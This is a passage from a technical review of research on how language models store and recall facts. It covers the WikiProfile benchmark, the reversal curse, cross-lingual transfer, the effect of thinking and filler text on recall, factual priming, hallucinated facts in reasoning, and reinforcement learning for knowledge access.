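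K therefore measures recognition, even when the score comes from inside the model. Predicting a person's employer from the name alone, as Allen-Zhu and Li's probes did, is harder. A perfect K* is still evidence that the weights contain information about the fact, if luck and surface features can't account for it, but not that a better prompt or sampling method would get the model to state the fact.

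Gekhman and colleagues suggest that chat training may partly explain why models fail to produce answers they know. Such training can concentrate probability on one answer, leaving little for others that were plausible before, or it can favor fluent answers over accurate ones. The researchers didn't test either idea, which would require comparing the chat models with the same models before that training.

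The evidence from larger models is limited. In a smaller experiment with 200 samples per question, Gekhman and colleagues found that the probe also beat every external function in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, on all four relations. The average gap was 12.5 percent, close to the 14 percent for the much smaller Llama, so the type of model probably matters at least as much as its size. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on most frontier models because developers don't give them access to the hidden states.

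*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) concludes instead that the facts models never produce are missing from the models, not merely hard to extract. Across five models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, between 67 and 93 percent of the tested facts were unknown, depending on the model and language, and a probe on the hidden states also marked these facts as unknown. But this probe predicts whether a model knows the answer and doesn't rank the right answer against wrong ones. It could correctly predict failure on the B58 question even though the hidden states favor "Volvo Buses" once someone supplies the name.

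The two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In *Inside-Out*, the models never produced a right answer to 56 percent of the questions, and for about five in six of those, the probe didn't rank the right answer first either. Most of the facts these models never stated were therefore either missing from the weights or stored in a way this probe could not detect.

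## Rare facts and reversed questions in frontier models

Outside researchers can compare a model's answers with and without the text in which it probably learned a fact, even though they can't probe the hidden states of most frontier models. Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark to make this comparison, and in February 2026 they published results for 13 models from Google and OpenAI. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models could reproduce at least 95 percent of the facts in their original passages. For about a quarter to a third of the facts, these models had stored the fact but couldn't reliably answer questions about it.

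### How WikiProfile sorts facts

The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, picked out names, dates and other details that could serve as answers. It rejected any that a reader could guess from the preceding text or that might change over time. It also wrote the questions. A check against Google Search identified questions with several possible answers, and if one question failed, the whole fact was dropped. After a final manual check, 2,150 facts remained, with ten questions each.

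One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three of its founders and ends just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. In the storage test, the model sees the passage and is asked for his name in two ways. The knowledge test omits the passage. It includes a direct question (who was the bassist?) and a reverse question (which band did Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again?), each in two wordings, plus four multiple-choice versions.

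Each model answered every question eight times with thinking (any text it generates before its final answer) and eight times without. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the roughly 4.5 million answers, and a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with its grades on 98.2 percent of a sample. The storage test counts only answers without thinking, so that a model can't work out the missing detail in writing.

The results place each fact in one of five profiles:

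- **Direct recall:** the model stores the fact and knows it without thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** the model stores the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- **Recall failure:** the model stores the fact but doesn't know it even with thinking.
- **Encoding failure:** the model neither stores nor knows the fact.
- **Inference without encoding:** the model fails the storage test but knows the fact with thinking.

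The storage test rarely misses a fact that a model can state without thinking. This happened with fewer than 0.5 percent of facts.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

| Model | Stored | Direct recall | Recall only with thinking | Recall failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5% | 66.4% | 13.0% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
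| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 63.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26 percent of the facts despite storing them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34 percent. With thinking, the figures fell to 11 and 12 percent. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered between 40 and 65 percent of the facts they stored but could not recall directly, but fewer than 20 percent of the facts that had failed the storage test. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for frontier models is now recall rather than storage.

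The figures slightly overstate the benefit of thinking, because they count a fact as known if the model knew it either with or without thinking. This ignores cases where thinking stops a model from stating a fact it could otherwise state. A second attempt of any kind would also help the models state some borderline facts. But a second attempt can't explain the whole benefit, since thinking also increased the number of questions these models answered correctly almost every time.

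Across the four sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open model family, the share of facts that the model failed to store fell from 85 percent in the smallest to 23 percent in the largest. The share that it stored but could not recall without thinking rose from about 13 to 40 percent. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that larger models store more facts but are not necessarily better at recalling them.

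The table suggests that recall improves with model size. Direct recall rose from 6 percent of stored facts in the smallest Gemma model to 24, 37 and then 47 percent in the largest. The small models had fewer recall failures mainly because they had stored so little. Recall can also improve when storage hardly changes. Gemini 3 Pro stored about as many facts as Gemini 2.5 Pro but directly recalled six percentage points more. But GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5 on both storage and direct recall.

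Calderon and colleagues' August 2026 summary of the study covered the same 13 models, so the figures describe the strongest models of late 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. The 95 percent storage figure applies only to the facts tested, which the researchers chose because models had probably stored them. This let them measure storage even in small models. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* tested other facts and found that the models had not stored most of them at all.

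### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, the fifth whose Wikipedia pages had the fewest views, with popular facts, the fifth whose pages had the most. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. Of the facts it stored, it directly recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones. The gap in recall exceeded 25 percentage points in several frontier models.

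Researchers usually assumed that models fail on rare facts because they never stored them. This still seems largely true of small models such as the four-billion-parameter Gemma, where the storage gap was much wider than in frontier models. Frontier models evidently do store many rare facts, and thinking helps most with recalling these. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

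The biography experiments offer a plausible reason. A rare fact probably appears in only a few texts, so the model has few wordings and sentence orders from which to learn the link to the name. Fine-tuning may make this worse, since weakly stored facts are the easiest to suppress. WikiProfile can't confirm either explanation, because nobody outside the companies knows how often the training data mentioned each fact, and page views are only a rough substitute for that count.

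### The reversal curse

Language models were known to struggle with reversed questions long before WikiProfile. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*." The name always came first in 30 of the facts, and the description always came first in another 30. The model saw each fact in 30 wordings.

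| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the largest model, with 175 billion weights, had learned a fact with the name first and was then given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Training on other facts in both orders, adding more facts, and using a question-and-answer format did not help. The models could easily reverse a statement in the prompt, so they were capable of the logic.

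This is an extreme case of the problem with Anya's birth city. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B given A, but the training objective doesn't require the probability of A given B to change. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training step may add information about B to the model's representation of A, but need not add information about A to its representation of B. A different objective can help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 percent accuracy on reversed names and descriptions for GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, compared with zero for Llama.

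The evidence from real facts is less clear. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name a celebrity's parent, it succeeded 79 percent of the time. They then reversed the question for the resulting 1,573 pairs, and GPT-4 named the celebrity child for only 33 percent of the parents. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. The reversed questions also start from much rarer names, so the drop may not be due to direction alone. Training may also have made GPT-4 less likely to identify private people, but Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

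In a companion to their study of biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li ran a controlled test of reversal in which they gave a model facts about a person and asked for the name. Accuracy on held-out people was close to zero, even when the question contained all six facts and asked only for the first name. Mixing reverse questions about other people into pretraining didn't help, nor did including five varied, shuffled biographies of each person with the full name in every sentence.

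Both methods that make facts extractable in the forward direction therefore fail in reverse. The model improved only when the biographies gave some of the facts before first mentioning the name. In every other version, the name came first, so the model never had to predict it from the facts. Repeating the name later probably didn't change this, because the model could copy it from the first sentence.

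Allen-Zhu and Li also gave GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*. It produced the next sentence 65.9 percent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 percent of the time. With Bible verses, it could find the preceding verse by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. This works because the numbers appear both before and after the verses in text on the web.

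### Training on reversed text

If a model can't learn a link backwards, one remedy is to give it backward text. The probability of a text can also be written as a product that runs from the last word to the first:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = ∏ p(w_t | w_{t+1}, …, w_N)

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on ordinary documents and reversed copies of them. The most effective reversal methods kept the normal word order within names or short chunks of text. For example, a reversed sentence about Tom Cruise's birth starts with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to" and ends with "born was Cruise".

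On the biographies, a model trained this way with names kept intact could give the full name of 99.0 percent of held-out people from all six facts. It could give the last name alone for only 0.3 percent, apparently because it had to state the first name before it could reach the last. A model trained with every word reversed gave the full name for 0 percent, because it had learned the names backwards, but it could give the last name alone for 99.3 percent.

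Reverse training also has the original problem with fixed biographies. Accuracy stayed near zero when the question gave only a birth date, even though each date matches only one or two people in the dataset. In a reversed biography, the name comes after almost all the other facts, so the model links it to the combination of those facts, just as a model trained on ordinary biographies links the employer to the birth date and city together.

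For a more realistic test, Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights on general text. Given a celebrity's parent, the standard model named the child 0.9 percent of the time. A model trained with the same amount of computation, half of it on reversed text, did so 3.6 percent of the time. With ten attempts, the standard model's rate rose to 3.9 percent and the reverse-trained model's to 10.4 percent. The gain was small, and the reverse-trained model did slightly worse on standard benchmarks. Only 5 percent of its reversed text kept names intact, because finding names in so many documents takes a lot of computation.

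### Recognizing an answer in the reverse direction

Frontier models do far better on reverse questions than these experiments suggest. In WikiProfile, GPT-5 correctly answered both wordings of the direct question for 82.9 percent of the facts it stored, and both wordings of the reverse question for 74 percent. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions. With thinking, GPT-5's gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2.

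The gap is probably small because the web states many facts in both orders. "Reverse" here refers only to the order in one Wikipedia passage. Some reverse questions also include an extra clue because they would otherwise have several right answers. For example, a question asking which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival has to name the director, and a model might identify the film from the director alone.

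The disadvantage disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice. Reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one of them.

But as with the Volvo B58, a link from the answer to the subject would be enough to recognize the right option. If Oasis is an option in a question about which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the model can recall where Oasis first played and choose it without any link from the club to the band. The result shows that the models have stored the fact in some form, but the link could equally be one-way, or two-way and hard to use.

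### One pass in two tasks, four passes in four

WikiProfile sets a much lower bar for storage than for knowledge. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. Suppose a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each task, independently of the others, whether or not the passage was there. The expected rates would be

stored: 1 − (1 − 0.9)² = 99%

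known: 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

These figures are close to the real ones, even though the model in this example is equally good at both kinds of task. A gap between storage and knowledge therefore does not by itself show that questions are harder than passages.

Assuming independence is unrealistic because all the tasks concern the same fact, and the two wordings in each direction even have the same answer. A model whose training data never mentioned Bobby Paterson will probably fail every question about him, while one whose training data covered him well will probably pass them all. If the model in the example always passed or failed all the tasks for a fact together, it would score 90 percent on both measures.

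The published figures allow a rough check for GPT-5. If its results in the two directions were independent, it would pass all four questions for 0.829 × 0.74, or 61 percent, of the facts it stored. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would pass for 74 percent. The actual figure is about 65 percent, much closer to the figure for independence. This supports the objection, but we should also expect it if models learn the two directions of a fact largely separately.

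GPT-5 failed at least one of the four questions for about 35 percent of the facts it stored, but it failed a direct question for only 17 percent, so much of the shortfall comes from requiring correct answers in both directions. The 17 percent figure is fairer to compare with storage, because the direct questions have the same answer as the storage tasks. It may still be somewhat too high, because the model had to pass both direct questions.

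The comparison between rare and popular facts has the same weakness. Gemini 3 Pro recalls 84.6 percent of popular facts and 63.3 percent of rare ones, where recalling a fact means passing all four questions. If the questions were independent, these rates would correspond to passing individual questions 95.9 and 89.2 percent of the time. Requiring all four thus turns a difference of 7 points into 21, while the lenient storage rule would shrink it to 1. The finding that rarity affects recall much more than storage could therefore be partly a product of the scoring.

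This objection does not apply to other results that use the same rule for both groups being compared. Frontier models recall popular facts more often than rare ones, and direct questions are easier for them than reverse ones. The storage test might favor direct questions because it has the same answers, but the difference between directions remained when Calderon and colleagues counted all facts instead of only the stored ones.

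The benefit of thinking also holds up, since the model answers the same four questions with and without it. The contrast between stored and unstored facts is weaker evidence. A model may have fallen only one question short on a stored fact, but it probably failed most of the questions about an unstored fact, so it had more answers to correct.

Lucky passes don't explain the high storage rates. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with a threshold of 0.99, which required every gradable answer to a question to be right. Frontier models still stored nearly all the facts, and they knew more than 10 percent of the facts only with thinking.

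### Whether the passage gives the answer away

A model may also pass the storage test without having stored the fact. The passages have a median length of about 100 words, which is sometimes enough for a good reader to infer a missing detail. The researchers tried to exclude such cases, but they relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge which details could be guessed. That model had apparently stored almost all of the facts, so it may not have been a reliable judge of how hard they are to guess.

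Few of the passages make the answer obvious, since the smallest Gemma passed the storage test for only 14 percent of the facts. But a frontier model can infer more from the same passage, even without writing out its reasoning. A better check would use passages about events after a model's training data ended. The model could succeed on those only by inference, so researchers could subtract its success rate there from the storage figures.

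The passage can also help a model that has stored the fact only in connection with the surrounding text. For example, a model trained on Allen-Zhu and Li's basic biographies would pass a storage test on Anya's employer if it was shown her birth date, city, university and major, but it couldn't answer a question that gave only her name. WikiProfile would classify this as a recall failure, although the model never learned the link between her name and her employer. The benchmark can't distinguish such cases from facts that are linked to the name but hard to retrieve.

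### Facts learned in another language

Asking a model the same question in different languages is one way to study what it can recall without a passage to read. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) contains 384 questions about Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, each translated into the other 11. For example, of the 12 Wikipedias, only the German one has an article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt's films.

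Their transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the article's language that the model also answers correctly in the language of the test:

transfer = (correct in both languages) / (correct in the article's language)

The best scores were 67.0 percent for GPT-4o and 65.0 percent for Gemini 2.0 Pro. So in about a third of cases, these models failed to state a fact they had just stated in another language. Some of the original answers must have been lucky guesses, but the comparison requires only one correct answer on each side, which avoids the main problem with WikiProfile's scoring.

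Gemini 2.0 Flash had a transfer score of 62.3 percent with the question alone and 96.0 percent when the prompt included the article in its original language, so translation was not the main difficulty. Naming only that language raised the score to 70.0 percent, and adding the article's title raised it to 75.8 percent. The model can therefore recall some facts when given a hint that does not state them.

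Facts transferred more easily between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro carried over every fact from German to Indonesian but only 23.5 percent from Portuguese to Japanese. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion weights, but another fivefold increase in size added only about 7 points. The bigger models answered more questions mostly because they knew more facts in the original language.

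Goldman and colleagues had to assume that a missing Wikipedia article meant there was little other text on the subject in that language. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, controlled the training text directly. They took an English-trained model with 572 million weights and continued its training on Persian. In the strictest version, they first removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the people, places and other subjects in their 500 test facts.

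The model then had to choose among five answers in Persian, four of them wrong but closely related to the right one. Most of the facts it had learned in English did not carry over, even though it only had to recognize the answer. When the wrong answers were chosen at random, it appeared to do much better, probably because it could match a Persian name with an Iranian city without knowing the fact.

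Rarity also affected transfer. Facts about Persian subjects, which are much rarer in the English training text, transferred at close to the rate of guessing, though the few that were very common in English transferred moderately well. A small model may transfer facts less well than a frontier model, but the experiment shows that learning a second language does not automatically make facts from the first available in the second.

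Larger models can recover some of these facts by switching languages. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, gave the ECLeKTic questions to models including Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen 3. Reasoning in the language of the question raised accuracy by 6 points. Prompting the model to consider where the fact came from and then reason in a language of its choice raised it by 15 points, with about the same amount of compute. That method reached 53.1 percent accuracy, compared with 51.0 percent when the model was told the language of the source article.

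## Why reasoning before answering helps recall

Thinking helps a model answer questions that take several steps. If asked for the capital of the country where a scientist was born, the model can write down the country first and then recall its capital. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on two-step questions with thinking switched off. The models got only 37 to 64 percent right, although they had stored every fact involved.

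The year in which Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame is a single fact, with nothing to work out. If the weights don't contain it, no amount of thinking can put it there. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, express this limit as

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

where c is the question, A the right answer, R the model's reply and M the trained model. I measures how much one thing reveals about another, so the reply can't reveal more about the right answer than the model already contains. Thinking can still help if a direct answer uses only part of that information. In WikiProfile, it recovered roughly half of the facts that the strongest models had stored but could not recall directly.

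### Right answers that appear only with thinking

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated how this works. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which all let users switch thinking on or off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. The models answered two sets of questions without web search. One was SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA. The other came from EntityQuestions and covered the same four relations as *Inside-Out*, such as a book's author or a person's spouse.

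The researchers sampled 100 answers per question in each condition and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers are right, the usual formula, given for example in *LUMOS* (2026), is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten answers, two of them right, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The score for a whole test is the average over its questions.

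Suppose thinking raises the number of right answers to one question from 10 in 100 to 60 in 100. Pass@1 rises from 0.1 to 0.6, but pass@100 is 1 either way because the model could already find the answer. If thinking raises the number from 0 to 3 in 100 on another question, pass@1 rises only to 0.03, while pass@100 rises from 0 to 1. An improvement at large k therefore means that the model is finding answers it almost never produced before, not just choosing better among its likely ones.

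Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, often by more at large k than at small k. It nearly doubled some of Qwen3-32B's scores on SimpleQA-Verified. But Gekhman and colleagues used Qwen's recommended settings, which differ between the two modes. With thinking, the model chose each token from the most probable ones that together made up 95 percent of the probability. Without thinking, the cutoff was 80 percent, which makes unlikely answers harder to reach and so may explain some of Qwen's gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same settings in both modes.

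Pass@k also rewards guessing. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves out multiple-choice tests because a model can cover a small set of options through repeated guessing. A hundred different guesses at the year of Pennington's induction would probably include the right one. Pass@100 would therefore rise even if thinking only made the answers more varied.

However, thinking also made single answers more accurate, which more variety would not do. Similarly, Calderon and colleagues rejected variety as the main explanation in WikiProfile because a larger share of a model's answers to the same question were right with thinking.

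### Questions labeled as complex

Perhaps some of these questions need more steps than they seem to. SimpleQA-Verified labels the questions that require reasoning or several steps, and about 90 percent have only one step. To compare the two kinds, Gekhman and colleagues combined the gains at every k into one number:

Ω = Σ k · d_k / Σ k

Here d_k is the relative increase in pass@k from thinking, and both sums run from k = 1 to 100, so large k counts most. Ω was not clearly higher for complex questions than for simple ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the uncertainty range for complex questions included zero.

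There were few complex questions, so this is weak evidence that steps don't matter. Zhao and colleagues found a much larger difference with GPT-5. Thinking raised its accuracy by 21.3 percentage points on SimpleQA and by 50.3 on FRAMES, a test whose questions often combine several facts. Thinking evidently helps with questions that take several steps, but the 21-point gain on SimpleQA, where most questions take one step, needs another explanation.

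Gekhman and colleagues also report that Ω was higher for weaker models. This is partly because a gain of 10 percentage points is a 100 percent increase for a model that starts at 10 percent, but only a 20 percent increase for one that starts at 50 percent.

### Filler text in place of thinking

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it produces the next token. Any text it writes before answering gives it more passes through those layers, and later tokens can draw on the results. In principle, the extra computation could help recall even if the text means nothing.

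To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. The model then answered as if it had written this text itself. Its accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions.

With its own thinking, the model scored about 28 and 57 percent on nearly the same questions. Filler therefore seems to provide well over half of the improvement in single answers. But it never fully matched real thinking on Ω, so the content of the thinking probably matters more for answers that the model rarely finds.

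Training may also have made the model better at answering in thinking mode, whatever the thinking contains. To test this, the researchers kept the model in thinking mode but included "Let me think." only once. The model did consistently worse than with the longer filler, so thinking mode alone is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of extra computation, though, because a single sentence may also look less like the thinking the model was trained on.

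One example is the year of Pennington's induction. The model answered 2019 without thinking but correctly answered 2018 with thinking, even though it had only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't carry out. Long filler also led to 2018, while a single "Let me think." led to a wrong answer. The two years are so close that luck could easily have played a part in this case.

On SimpleQA-Verified, adding more filler improved results up to about 2,048 tokens, but results then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

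Gekhman and colleagues mention that early studies of filler text found no benefit, and that later ones had to train models to use it. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice tests in Llama and Qwen models. Developers had not trained these models to think before answering, so a preference for thinking mode can't explain the gains. But the 12.4-point gain was the best result from many combinations of filler type and length, some of which lowered accuracy severely, and larger models gained less.

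### Recalling related facts first

Gekhman and colleagues read the model's thinking and found that it mostly listed possible answers, described searches or recalled facts related to the question, with few logical steps. They suggest that writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to recall. They call this factual priming, after the way one idea brings up related ideas in human memory.

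They prepared the facts for their test in three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted every complete factual statement from the thinking.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed statements that only repeated the question.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed statements that connected an answer to the question, both for the right answer and for the one the model had given.

The model then answered again under two conditions. In one, the list was in the prompt and thinking was switched off. In the other, the list replaced the model's thinking. As a control, the researchers used meaningless text of similar length. The facts worked considerably better than the control in both conditions. Even with thinking switched off, the facts recovered most of the improvement in pass@k that thinking had produced. On EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking with the list worked as well as the full thinking, which was much longer.

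The third step kept statements that mentioned the right answer in another context. These could turn recall into recognition, because the model only has to pick the right name from the list. The researchers therefore tried a stricter filter that removed every statement containing the answer. The benefit shrank but remained well above the control, so related facts help even when the answer isn't among them.

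It's less clear that the model needed those facts to find the answer. It may have retrieved the answer early on and then recalled facts that fit it, and a list of such facts could point to the answer without naming it. To rule this out, the researchers could have used only the facts that came before the answer first appeared.

The main example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. The model answered Jitari Malla without thinking, but when allowed to think, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. With thinking switched off, it also answered correctly when the prompt included the list but didn't say that Birendra was the tenth. When meaningless text replaced the list, it named the seventh king.

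The Birendra example may not be the best one for priming, because a model that knows the order of succession can find him by counting to the tenth king, without having stored a direct link between "tenth king" and Birendra. GPT-4 similarly found the preceding Bible verse by subtracting one from the verse number. Working through several steps may therefore help with some questions that seem to need only one.

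Priming could also help a model recall facts that it has linked to the surrounding text instead of the name, as in the basic biographies. If the model first recited Anya Briar Forger's biography from the beginning, it would produce the text that cues her employer and could continue to "Meta Platforms". The experiments described here didn't test this, but it would explain how thinking can make up for a missing link to the name.

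### Invented facts in the thinking

Facts that a model recalls for itself may be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked each extracted fact with a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that could search the web. They kept only thinking texts with at least one fact and no facts of uncertain status, and compared how often the final answers were right:

| Thinking | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
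| All facts correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false fact | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Hard questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared texts about the same question. For each question with at least ten texts containing false facts and at least ten without, they plotted accuracy with false facts against accuracy without them. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, and the researchers interpret a slope below 1 as a sign that false facts go with more wrong answers.

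This evidence is weaker than it looks. Accuracy estimated from as few as ten texts is noisy, and noise on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even if false facts make no difference. The average gap within questions would be more informative. The comparison also doesn't show that false facts cause wrong answers, since a model that remembers a subject poorly may produce both. An experiment could test for causation by inserting false facts into otherwise correct thinking.

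The researchers instructed the checker to mark a fact incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so it could have rejected true but obscure facts. They reviewed 20 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them.

They also calculated how accurate the model would be if it used only some of its thinking:

| Thinking used | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
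| Only texts with facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only texts whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

This check would be of little use in a chatbot, because anyone who can run it could also search for the answer. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding correct intermediate facts during training instead.

### More attempts and more false answers

Thinking can make a model answer questions it would otherwise decline. Zhao and colleagues gave 800 SimpleQA questions to models that can answer with little or no thinking. They told most of them to answer only when sure. In this table, the first figure is without thinking and the second with it, and the last column follows from the other two:

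| Model | Right | Wrong | Share of attempts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 8% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 5% → 10% |

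GPT-5 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more of both, so its answers were little more reliable. Much of its higher accuracy seems to come from answering more often, although about a third of the additional answers were right, so it had been declining some questions it could answer. Answering more often can't explain the gains in WikiProfile, which excludes declined answers from its grades. The small Qwen models mostly learned to decline, probably because they had stored few of these facts.

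Letting models think before answering helped much more than letting them think for longer. Across 14 models, Zhao and colleagues found that longer thinking did not consistently improve accuracy. On SimpleQA, raising OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from low to high effort increased the share of false answers by 25 points, and 95 percent of the new false answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. In one case, its wording went from "maybe in 2005" to fairly sure of that year after it invented supporting details.

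More thinking doesn't always have this effect. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that don't exist, reasoning models fabricated more than other models did, but gpt-oss-20b fabricated less at medium effort than at low effort. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found that when Qwen3 models thought before answering, they got some trivia questions wrong that they had answered correctly without thinking.

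Training a model to think before answering may itself reduce recall. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), a Llama model with eight billion parameters averaged 35.2 percent on two factual tests before fine-tuning on examples of reasoning and 25.6 percent afterward. Because fine-tuning changed the model's weights, the loss could come from that change and not from thinking before an answer.

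### Rewarding right answers

Developers usually train models to think with reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to a question, and training makes the better ones more probable. In the version that Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, used, the strength of the push depends on how an answer's reward r_k compares with the average for its group:

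A_k = r_k − average(r)

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single right answer among eight has A_k = 7/8 and each wrong one has A_k = −1/8. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every A_k is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Ma and Hewitt trained gpt-oss-20b in this way on trivia questions. Accuracy rose from 60.1 to 70.0 percent on other trivia questions and from 30.7 to 34.9 percent on real search questions, but only from 3.5 to 4.1 percent on SimpleQA. The thinking grew from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and they found no consistent improvement in its content. Often the trained model simply stated the right answer earlier.

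The training may improve recall directly rather than improve the model's thinking. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning improves recall even when the model gives only the answer. A Llama model with eight billion weights improved from 30.2 to 46.4 percent on search questions. The researchers had excluded test questions about any fact used in the training. Prompting the original model to think step by step helped much less. SimpleQA was again the exception, probably because the model gave too few right answers to reward.

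The original models could usually find the same answers if they had 256 attempts, so the training mainly made unlikely answers more likely. After training, the models also correctly answered 6 to 13 percent of the test questions that they had previously failed in all 128 attempts. Questions of this kind were also the most useful for training. Training on them alone produced 83 percent of the full improvement, compared with 31 percent for an equal number of questions that the model already answered correctly at least half the time. The model produced some correct answers during the many attempts in training, and the reward then made those answers more common.

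In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) test more strictly whether such training helps a model state facts it already stores. They trained a Qwen model with eight billion weights on questions it couldn't answer, about facts that seemed to be absent from web text. They then tested it on facts that were common in web text but that it had failed to state in three attempts. The two sets shared no relations. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the common facts from 0 to 10.1 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same training questions raised it to only 1 percent.

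Most of the benefit came from letting the model learn from its own recent answers. Fine-tuning it on correct answers it had generated before training gave 2.4 percent, but repeatedly generating new answers and fine-tuning on the correct ones gave 9.6 percent.

Zhang and colleagues think that reinforcement learning teaches models to search through related knowledge. Asked about medical code 57.95, for instance, a reasoning model first recalls the chapter and the range of codes it belongs to. Prompting ordinary chat models to do the same closed much of their gap to reasoning models. On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, DeepSeek's chat model scored 23.7 points lower than its reasoning model when asked directly and 7.5 points lower when prompted this way. But medical codes are organized in a hierarchy, which most facts about people and places lack.

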